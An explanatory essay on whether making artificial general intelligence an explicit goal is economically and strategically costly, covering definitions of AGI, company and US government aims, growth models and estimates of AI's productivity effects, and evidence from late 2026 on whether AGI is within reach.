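# The economic and strategic costs of making artificial general intelligence an explicit goal

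## What does it mean to make AGI an explicit goal?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person in nearly every domain. Both terms describe a level of ability, not a particular machine or method. Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models have made AGI their goal, and some officials in Washington want the United States to reach it before China does. Critics think the goal itself leads these companies and officials to make bad decisions about research, money, products and national strategy. Proponents answer that AGI would bring large benefits, that it is within reach, and that most of the work toward it pays for itself long before AGI is achieved.

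*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper on military technology by Mark Gubrud, a quarter of a century before the current boom. Gubrud used it for machines that could rival the human brain and replace human intelligence in almost any operation. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently coined the term in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

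### Three definitions and one imagined system

The best-known definition of AGI is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition compares AI with human workers, but OpenAI did not specify which humans it meant, or whether the work includes physical jobs such as plumbing.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind instead proposed a scale. *Position: Levels of AGI* grades a system on how well it performs and how wide a range of non-physical tasks it can handle. Above the lowest level, the system is compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate people. An "Emerging AGI" does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent AGI" reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults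 on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th. The top level is superintelligence, where the system outperforms everybody. Morris and colleagues think the Competent level fits most earlier ideas of AGI. A system that can do the tasks qualifies even if it is never deployed.

A third, looser sense of AGI is matching human cognition, which researchers have tried to define more precisely. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard. It uses a theory of human abilities from psychometrics, the science of mental testing, to divide cognition into ten domains, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each domain is worth 10%, and only a score of 100% counts as AGI. The paper calls this human-level AI, as distinct from "economy-level" AI, and does not offer the score as a forecast of automation.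 Burnell and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, also use ten faculties, but their comparison group is a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, rather than the skilled adults used in the company's 2023 ladder.

A hypothetical AI outperforms 60% of skilled adults at most desk work, from drafting contracts to debugging software. It can learn an unfamiliar task from instructions within a session, but it loses everything it learned when the session ends, so someone has to brief it again each morning and check what it did the day before.

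On the Google DeepMind ladder, this system is a Competent AGI, because that level requires clearing the 50th percentile on most tasks, not all of them. By the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, it is not AGI. Long-term memory storage is one of their ten domains, and a zero there caps the total score at 90%. When they tested GPT-5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, it scored zero on long-term storage and 57% overall. The system probably isn't AGI under OpenAI's definition either, because a worker who needs a briefing every morning is hardly "highly autonomous", and because Morris and colleagues judge OpenAI's threshold to be closer to their Virtuoso level than to Competent. If the laboratory improved the system until it beat 99 of every 100 skilled adults and could finish a whole project unsupervised within a single session, it would plausibly meet OpenAI's definition,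 but it would still fail the Hendrycks standard because it would still lack long-term memory.

A cruder test of AGI is profit. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) reports that a leaked agreement between OpenAI and its early backer Microsoft tied AGI to whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. The forgetful system would pass this test if enough firms were willing to pay for it.

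*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies several definitions of AGI to a claim people actually make, that today's generative systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under the psychometric definition or one based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and it could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that the systems were replacing labour. One author did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts may not hold for later models. The disagreement between definitions is more robust than the scores, because the definitions measure different things and more evidence about a system will not change that. These results do not show whether such a loosely defined goal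 leads to bad decisions.

### An explicit goal and a by-product

AGI is an explicit goal for a company when the company states it as an aim and uses it to guide decisions. A company could also reach AGI, on any of these definitions, without trying to. For example, it might improve its coding tools every year because customers pay for better ones, until the tools can do most desk work. Having AGI as an explicit goal matters when a company must decide whether to build a product that would sell now but from which its researchers would learn nothing about generality, or whether to fund an expensive experiment from which they might learn a great deal but which has no customer.

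OpenAI's charter clearly makes AGI an explicit goal. OpenAI set out to "directly build safe and beneficial AGI", but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so. It also promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that rival and start helping it. This promise makes sense only if OpenAI believed AGI was a definite endpoint that a developer could reach.

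Statements are imperfect evidence of a firm's goals, though. A firm can talk about AGI to raise money and then behave like any software company, or it can drop the word and keep the aim. OpenAI has partly dropped the word, at least on paper. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps the sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but it uses the acronym only twice, compared with twelve times in the charter, and omits the promise to assist a rival. The German news site heise online, in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), interpreted the text as a shift from the future towards the present. Yet Altman, who runs the company, still says its goal is to put "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible. He also concedes that buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue looks "weird", and explains it by a belief in universal prosperity. The behaviour that critics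 attribute to the AGI goal therefore continues, even though the company's stated principles hardly mention AGI.

Three kinds of decision maker can hold the goal, and they may want different things even when they appear together in public. The AI laboratory decides what to research and what to release. The company or investor that pays for its compute (the chips, data centres and power that AI runs on) decides how much to invest and how long to wait for a return. The state decides what to fund, what to regulate and what to treat as a national security matter.

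The Stargate venture had three stated purposes on the day it was launched, and only two of them involved AGI. OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the software company Oracle launched it at the White House on 21 January 2025, intending to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure over four years. SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility. In OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the partners said they looked forward to developing AI, "and in particular AGI". According to Hendrix (2025) in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's head and Stargate's chairman, told President Trump that AGI was coming "very, very soon" but was "not the goal", because superintelligence would come after it. Trump talked about buildings and jobs. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal,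 he said the venture's purpose was to build infrastructure for the next generation of advances in AI.

### How the goal reached Washington

By then the idea had been circulating in Washington for some time. *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) describes technologists telling officials that whichever country invented AGI first would gain enormous geopolitical advantages. In September 2024 Senator Richard Blumenthal said at a hearing that, according to the latest predictions, AGI was one to three years away.

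The most explicit official proposal came that November from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, a reference to the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The commissioners wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the AI supply chain to have a "DX" rating, which the Pentagon uses to move an order to the front of a supplier's queue. All twelve members voted for the report.

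The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". That is the top level on Google DeepMind's AGI scale. The commission had asked Congress to race to superintelligence but called it AGI. An official who supported the proposal with the scale's Competent level in mind would have been supporting a different project.

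The executive branch did not adopt the wording. In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race", and Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, summarised its aim as American supremacy over China in AI. Horowitz and Kahn noted that the plan avoids explicit mention of AGI, though it favours frontier models (the most capable of their time) and large expansions of infrastructure, much as the AI companies had hoped. The government also defines winning by market share and influence, which are matters of degree, rather than by reaching AGI. On its *AI Action Plan* website, the winner is whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" and so gets to set global standards. The headings of *America's AI Action Plan* include enabling AI adoption and speeding it up inside government, neither of which requires AGI.

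Policy since then has followed the same line. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to adopt AI faster. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations (2026) place it within a wider agenda of keeping US technological dominance over China. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence". The new official term is "super intelligence", and *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. In federal documents after that date, the phrase may mean only AI, so its use is poor evidence that the government has adopted superintelligence, in the sense used here, as a goal.

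The United States has a stated goal of dominance in AI, and an advisory body once urged it to race for AGI, but its written policy does not make AGI a goal. Critics who say Washington is pursuing AGI therefore have to argue from what it funds and permits.

### Telling the goal's costs from the costs of AI

Much of the dispute depends on a few ideas from economics, including opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative given up. If a laboratory assigns its best engineers to work on general ability for a year, the cost includes whatever they would otherwise have built, perhaps a profitable tool for hospital billing. That loss doesn't appear in the laboratory's accounts, so people can easily disagree about its size.

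A general-purpose technology is one that most industries use and that keeps improving for decades. Electricity is the usual example. The diffusion of a technology, meaning its spread into everyday use across firms, government and households, can take far longer than its invention. Horowitz and Kahn note that Volta's battery dates from 1799 and Tesla's work on alternating current from the late 1880s, and that most homes did not have a power outlet until many years after that. They expect AI to follow a similar course. Someone who thinks AGI would speed up its own adoption will not accept that it must spread as slowly as electricity did.

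Many complaints about the pursuit of AGI are about haste, hype, or the amount of money going into AI. To separate these from complaints about the goal itself, we can ask whether each alleged cost would exist if the same people invested heavily in AI without aiming at AGI. If a data centre stands half empty because the customers never came, the goal is not to blame, because a firm that had built it to run ordinary office software would suffer the same loss. But suppose a laboratory turns down a profitable product because its leaders think it a distraction from general intelligence. The forgone profit is a cost of the goal, because they would have accepted the product without it.

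Some costs will be only partly due to the goal. Borhane Blili-Hamelin, who co-wrote a paper urging researchers to stop treating AGI as their guiding aim, told Hendrix that the bad scientific habits the paper describes all exist independently of AGI, but that the vagueness of the term makes them much worse. If that is right, only the added harm should count as a cost of the goal.

The question also holds the amount of investment fixed, but the goal of AGI may be the reason the investment is so large. Son might not have invested SoftBank's money in better office software. For any cost that grows with spending, it therefore also matters whether investors would have spent as much without that goal.

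## How much would AGI be worth?

Aiming at AGI makes economic sense only if AGI would be worth much more than the AI that companies would build anyway. Proponents think it would be, because AGI could do most of the cognitive work that people are now paid to do, its owner could run another copy for the cost of the compute, and it could do research, including research into better AI. Economists' estimates vary widely. One of the best-known is that AI will raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years, while in some growth models output heads towards infinity.

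### The laboratories' case

Leaders of AI companies tend to mention medicine and science before GDP. Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, went into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually be the best way to speed up biomedical research. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), lists medicine, science and poverty reduction among the benefits. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly accelerate economic growth. He wrote this while calling for slower development, so he evidently doesn't think the size of the benefits alone determines how fast to pursue them.

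Amodei explains his reasoning about growth most clearly in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), which discusses "Powerful AI", his name for something close to AGI. If AI could do most cognitive tasks far better than people, he expects very fast growth from quicker science, better technology and more efficient operations, and even faster growth if AI builds better AI. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, raised the possibility of sustained growth of 10–20% a year, according to Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*. An economy growing at 15% a year doubles in about five years, compared with about 35 years for the American economy at its usual 2%.

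OpenAI has similar hopes. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) list the company's three main goals as building an automated AI researcher, accelerating the economy and giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". They believe that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. A year earlier, in an essay excerpted in *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025), Altman called scientific progress the biggest driver of progress overall and expected "enormous" gains in the quality of life from speeding it up.

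All of these people sell AI, and their essays are not economic models. But economists have modeled what would happen if AI did most work, and some of their models produce growth at least as fast as Amodei's.

### How growth could feed on itself

Growth economists usually explain a country's output with labour, capital (machines, buildings, computers) and ideas, meaning the accumulated knowledge of how to make things. A simple version is:

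Output = capital^0.4 × (ideas × labour)^0.6

The exponents match the shares of American income that go to capital, about 40%, and to workers, about 60%. If a country doubles its capital and changes nothing else, output rises by only 32%, because the new machines have too few people to run them. If it also doubles its workforce, output doubles. Normally it can't do this, because a richer country can buy more machines but can't quickly raise more adults.

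AGI would loosen the limit that the supply of workers puts on growth. If an AI can do a worker's job, its owner can add workers by buying compute, so part of each year's output can go into more labour as well as more machines. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the research on this case and finds that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even if nobody automated research, because machines could then make more machines.

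Automating research adds a second feedback loop. Ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so doubling the resources that go into research raises the stock of ideas by only about 27% in the long run, on one widely used estimate. If capital and labour also double, the formula gives an eventual rise in output to about 2.3 times its old level. Because output more than doubles when inputs double, the economy can pay for each doubling sooner than the last. Economists call this explosive growth, and in the mathematics it ends in a "singularity", a date at which output becomes infinite. In practice, energy or materials would run short first, but growth could be very fast before they did.

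*GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, simulates a feedback loop in which investment buys compute, compute automates tasks, automation raises output, and the extra output funds more investment. The model also includes factors that slow this loop, such as production bottlenecks, investment frictions and energy limits. Users choose the assumptions, so its results are scenarios rather than forecasts. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the arguments over whether AI could cause explosive growth. They found it plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence was unwarranted.

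*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops, in which advances in one field of research help other fields and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating software research fully and other sectors by 5% produced a singularity within six years. The 5% is modest, but full automation of software research is a much stronger assumption than Altman and Pachocki's hope for 2028, in which AI does part of the research and people do the rest.

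### Weak links

Growth slows wherever a necessary task still needs a person. Suppose a company spends 100 hours of staff time on each application to approve a new drug. If AI does 50 of those hours at no cost, the same staff can prepare twice as many applications. If it does 90, they can prepare ten times as many, and if it does 99, a hundred times as many. In general, when AI takes over a fraction *f* of the hours, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*), so most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. This arithmetic assumes that the company needs every task and can't make up for a missing safety review by writing a longer summary.

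Economists call the tasks that hold everything else back weak links. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal, an O-ring, failed. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that growth won't speed up much until AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Past growth in computing power seems to support this. As quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones says an ordinary desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but people have not become 100 million times more productive. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, so by the same reasoning, unlimited free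 software would make the country only about 2% richer.

The rule also gives a rough estimate of how much a purely cognitive AGI could raise output. About 62% of American workers do knowledge work. If AI did all of it for free, and everyone it displaced moved into the remaining jobs, output would rise to about 2.6 times its present level. Output would then level off unless AI also improved robots or sped up the discovery of new ideas.

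Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fitted a weak-link model to American economic history. They found that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people on individual tasks, and that the gains from automation come mainly from replacing people with these faster-improving machines. The model's near-term forecasts are modest. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites forecasts that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

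Jones and Tonetti also ran a scenario in which "Moore's Law", the rapid, steady improvement in computer chips, applies everywhere. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth in that case reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blog's author expects at least 30% by then, mostly because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. They all accept that weak links exist but disagree about how soon AI will remove them.

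AI companies may also want to keep some weak links in place. "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want," Altman and Pachocki write, and they expect people to keep deciding what is worth doing, which is very close to choosing which matrix to invert. If people keep that job and it takes them time, growth will be slower than in the models where AI does everything.

### Acemoglu's estimate

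The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu approached the question from the other end, by asking which tasks AI could profitably do within ten years and how much money it would save on them. His estimate first circulated in 2024, and Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, is the published version. The formula is short:

Productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The formula is a version of Hulten's theorem, which holds that when something gets a little cheaper to produce, productivity rises in proportion to how much the economy spends on it.

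Acemoglu started from research suggesting that AI could help with about 20% of the work people do. He then assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for only 23% of that work within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. By averaging the results of experiments on writing and customer support, he estimated that AI would save 27% of labour costs on these tasks. Labour makes up a little over half of their total cost, so the overall saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade. He suspected that even this was too high, because tasks that lack a clear measure of success are harder for AI to learn, and his adjusted figure was below 0.53%.

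Both inputs now look low. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, uses the same kind of formula with newer evidence on what AI can do, how widely people use it and how much it saves. In the paper's middle scenario, AI can affect 30% of tasks by 2030 and people use it 40% of the time when those tasks come up, so AI is used in 12% of all work. The table compares the paper's three scenarios with Acemoglu's estimate. Both savings columns account for labour's share of costs, but the paper measures savings in logarithms, which are higher than ordinary percentages when the saving is large. Its final figures differ slightly from the simple product because they come from solving the full model.

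| Estimate | Share of tasks done with AI | Average saving | Productivity gain | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 14% | 0.66% | Ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 4% | 18% | 0.7% | By 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 12% | 27% | 3.1% | By 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 30% | 48% | 13.4% | By 2030 |

Acemoglu's ten-year estimate is about the same as the modest scenario's estimate for 2030. In each scenario, GDP rises by more than productivity because firms respond by investing in more capital. GDP ends up 1.6%, 8.3% and 32.4% higher in the three scenarios than it would have been without AI.

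The higher scenarios require AI use to spread very quickly, though. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues put the share of tasks affected by AI at 14% and its use on those tasks at a tenth of the time, or 1.4% of all work. They consider the 14% conservative. Even so, the substantial scenario requires the 1.4% to grow roughly ninefold in three and a half years, and the extreme one more than twentyfold.

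Other Anthropic researchers had a higher estimate for models that already existed. TIME reported their estimate that total factor productivity would grow by an extra 1.1% a year if everybody who could benefit adopted such models over a decade. That is more than fifteen times Acemoglu's annual rate. They based the time savings on conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, which implied that AI made people about five times as fast at a task. Korinek and colleagues started with only about a quarter of that gain, measured in logarithms, because field trials and studies of leading firms had found much smaller gains. The smaller figure seems safer, since a conversation with a chatbot doesn't show how long someone later spent fixing the result.

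### Why the two approaches differ

Acemoglu assumed that AI can do a limited set of tasks, while in the models of explosive growth it can do nearly all tasks, including research. His formula works well for small changes but is much less suitable for AGI, because it treats the rest of the economy as roughly unchanged. His estimate is therefore best understood as the value of a useful but limited technology, and it is of little help in estimating what AGI would be worth.

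*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Acemoglu of claiming to cover all of AI's economic effects but leaving out the most important ones. It singles out research, arguing that even a fairly mild change there, such as more fields making advances with deep learning, could double productivity growth.

That objection is fair, but including research doesn't automatically produce a boom. Korinek and colleagues included it, and even in their extreme scenario the stock of ideas was only 0.6% larger by 2030. In their model, research gets a fixed share of GDP, so if AI makes the economy 5% bigger, the research budget also grows by 5%. That raises the growth rate of ideas by less than 5%, for example from 1.00% a year to less than 1.05%. The effect builds up over decades, and physical work such as running experiments still slows research.

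Korinek also co-wrote the paper by Davidson and colleagues in which a singularity arrives within six years. The two results are compatible because the Anthropic model leaves out some of the feedback by which automated research speeds up automation, and its builders describe their research effects as "likely a lower bound". According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, more than one outside economist who read a draft thought the model might understate how much AI could speed up technological progress, while some thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment. The estimate of AGI's value therefore depends heavily on whether AI can improve AI with little human help, which is partly a question about whether AGI is within reach.

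### Checking the work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that someone must check the work machines do, and that this checking will become the scarce input. Most growth models leave it out and treat a task as finished once a machine has done it. The cost of automating a task falls as compute gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. As the gap widens, AI can do more work that is too expensive for people to check.

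Suppose the drug company's AI writes each application in seconds, but a specialist needs ten hours to check it. The company can then produce at most ten times as many applications as before. If the AI becomes a better writer but its mistakes become so subtle that checking takes 40 hours, the limit falls to two and a half times as many.

Catalini and colleagues think this explains why AI caught on first in chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can judge the result in seconds. They also expect fewer people to be able to check AI's work well. Junior staff become experts partly by doing routine work, and if AI takes over that work, fewer of them will learn enough to supervise the AI. Senior staff are also turning their knowledge into training data for the systems that will replace them.

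Catalini and colleagues warn that the obvious answer, having AI check AI, gives false confidence because the checker may share the blind spots of the system that made the mistake. If this were always true, verification would firmly limit the value of AGI, but the problem must vary a lot by task. An automatic test can often catch a faulty program, but there is no quick test of whether a corporate strategy was wise. The theory is more convincing for long projects with delayed results, which are also what would distinguish AGI from today's better tools.

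OpenAI accepts part of the point. In *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), its finance chief, Sarah Friar, writes that customers should measure the cost of a successful outcome, including retries, oversight and errors. By that measure, a model with a low price may still be expensive to use if it needs constant supervision.

### Value to society and profit to the builder

Anthropic's scenarios allow a rough guess at what AGI might add beyond ordinary progress in AI. US GDP in 2030 is $36.3 trillion in the substantial scenario and $44.4 trillion in the extreme one, a difference of $8.1 trillion a year. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require recursive self-improvement, meaning AI doing the research that produces better AI. Even a one-in-twenty chance of that gain would be worth about $400 billion a year on average, which helps explain why proponents accept long odds. But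 Anthropic doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios, and the model leaves out catastrophic risks and financial crises. The gain would also be spread across the whole country, and most of it might never reach the company that built the AI.

The gains might not reach most workers either. In the extreme scenario, total income from labour is only 0.5% higher than it would have been without AI, while income from capital is 81% higher. "Capital" in the model covers everything from data centres to office buildings, so the 81% is not an estimate of AI companies' profits. Anthropic (2026) said in its economic policy framework that the central challenge would be sharing growth rather than stimulating it, and Amodei worries about an economy stuck on "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality".

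A company that builds AGI would earn only what customers pay, minus its costs. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%. A business that had been spending $1,000 a month on the model could now get the same work for $200. It saves $800 a month, and OpenAI's revenue from the model falls unless customers buy five times as much. OpenAI expects cheaper AI to make more work worth doing, so customers may well buy that much more, but competition could push prices down further. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman imagines companies selling intelligence as a basic utility, like water or electricity. People would pay far more for water than their water company charges, and they keep the difference.

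GDP can also miss some of this value. Altman predicted that GDP might plummet in a "forever deflationary world". If the price of a legal document fell from $500 to $5, recorded spending on such documents could fall even though many more people had one. Statisticians try to correct for falling prices, but they find it hard to value a service that keeps getting better or that people couldn't afford before.

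Figures for the size of the market are even less informative about profit. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) says Anthropic has been boasting of a $30 trillion "total addressable market" as it prepares to sell shares to the public. That is about as much as the American economy produces in a year. Such a figure counts the revenue a company might pursue, before subtracting competitors' shares and the cost of compute. Amodei seems to accept the distinction between market size and profit. He said in a Bloomberg interview, according to notes published by Stellar Moments, that AI could be the most transformative technology in history and some AI companies could still fail.

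Profit can also exceed the value to society. Catalini and colleagues describe firms that put AI to work without checking it properly because they keep the savings while others bear much of the damage. A bank might save millions by letting AI approve loans, while its borrowers and eventually taxpayers pay for mistakes nobody noticed. Measured output would rise in the meantime. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make such firms pay for the harm, which would bring the private return on AI closer to its value to society.

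## Is AGI within reach?

These gains will arrive only if somebody can build AGI, which many critics doubt. Critics make four different claims. Some think AGI is a long way off. Some think today's methods will never produce it, however much companies spend on them. Others think the idea of AGI makes no sense. A few accept that companies may well build it, but deny that AI's large effects on the world would begin at that point. Critics often treat these claims as one, even though some are incompatible. AGI can't be both a meaningless idea and thirty years away, for example. Better models could also disprove some of the claims but would have no bearing on others.

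### Four kinds of doubt

Critics who think AGI is far off often cite a survey that asked whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, not when AGI would arrive. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) polled its community for a report on the future of AI research, and 475 people responded. About two-thirds of them worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) reports that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

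That answer is an opinion about methods, so a researcher who expected a new method to deliver AGI within five years could also have given it. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people. The survey also found that 77% would rather prioritize systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit than pursue AGI directly, a preference someone could hold regardless of when they expected AGI to arrive.

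A 2023 survey of almost 3,000 AI researchers is a better guide to timing. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, they gave a 50% chance that by 2047 AI could do every job better and more cheaply than people.

The computer scientist Cal Newport makes the case against current methods in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026). He writes about superintelligence rather than AGI, but he is criticising the same companies and the same technology, the large language models (LLMs) behind ChatGPT and Claude. He says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or even whether it is possible, and that making LLMs bigger won't be nearly enough. If it is possible at all, he thinks it is "many, many key technical innovations" away. The companies reply that their models will make those innovations by programming better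 versions of themselves. Newport dismisses this as a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, called AGI an illusion in his 2025 paper *The Myth of AGI*. He argued that no machine can have a "general intelligence", and that people who expect machines to develop goals and a will to survive are treating software as if it were a person. On this view, asking when AGI will arrive is a mistake.

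In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Everyone could see when the bomb worked, and it changed the world at once, but they expect neither to be true of AGI. They imagine a more competent version of o3, a newly released OpenAI model at the time, that could find any web page and run any program it needed. It could play superhuman chess by downloading a chess engine. It would plausibly meet some definitions of AGI but still fail badly at many real jobs. Economic effects would come later, as firms built products around it, retrained staff and reorganised their work.

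### How the weaknesses of 2025 look now

In 2025 critics complained that LLMs reasoned shallowly, stumbled on problems slightly different from familiar ones, and learned nothing from experience. As of late 2026, LLMs appear to reason much more deeply and to handle such problems somewhat better, but they still appear to learn almost nothing from experience.

On reasoning, the AAAI panel acknowledged impressive progress but wanted guarantees of correctness and depth, because an LLM's argument can sound plausible and still contain a false step. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics, puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. According to Williams (2026), in *An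 Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, instead of an ordinary paper.

The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library checked the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false argument.

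It is hard to call that reasoning shallow, and it came with the kind of guarantee the AAAI panel had asked for. But Alpöge guided the search. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account. He started in simpler mathematics, then directed the search to an area where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end of the work, which took months. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that Quanta Magazine contrasted this with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Those results are probably better evidence of what a model can do without an expert, though the Riemann proof shows more about how deep its contribution can go.

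The way the proof was checked also gives some support to the AAAI respondents' views. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that symbolic AI, which follows explicit logical rules, would have to supply at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning. Lean's checker is symbolic in this sense, so an LLM that uses it to check its work is more than a scaled-up LLM.

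Scores on broader tests have risen quickly too. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) is a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, on which the best model at the time scored 8%. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 on its release in November 2026, though the model could use tools, which may explain part of the rise. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Jack Clark of Anthropic describes as an attempt to represent all of AI progress, combines more than 40 such tests into one score. According to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November, Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is roughly four months of progress at that pace. The index tracks how quickly models are improving, but no score on it corresponds to AGI, so it can't be used to measure how far they are from AGI.

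Generalisation, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems, is harder to judge. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Google, contains 544 questions that almost anyone would find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of a question. Misreading images caused 73% of the errors, and extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text. The researchers chose from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the results exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use.

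An error rate of a few percent matters more in a long job than in an exam. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes a 20-step job without a mistake only 54% of the time, if errors are independent and nobody catches them. This is why Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors proposed measuring reliability separately from accuracy, in a paper that the Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes. A model can get much better at hard questions and still make occasional mistakes on easy ones.

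Some apparent failures of generalisation come from the test's set-up rather than the model. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC, a test built from unfamiliar puzzles. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and eventually deleted its older moves. When the experimenters kept the reasoning and condensed the older moves, the score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much. It still missed most of the available score.

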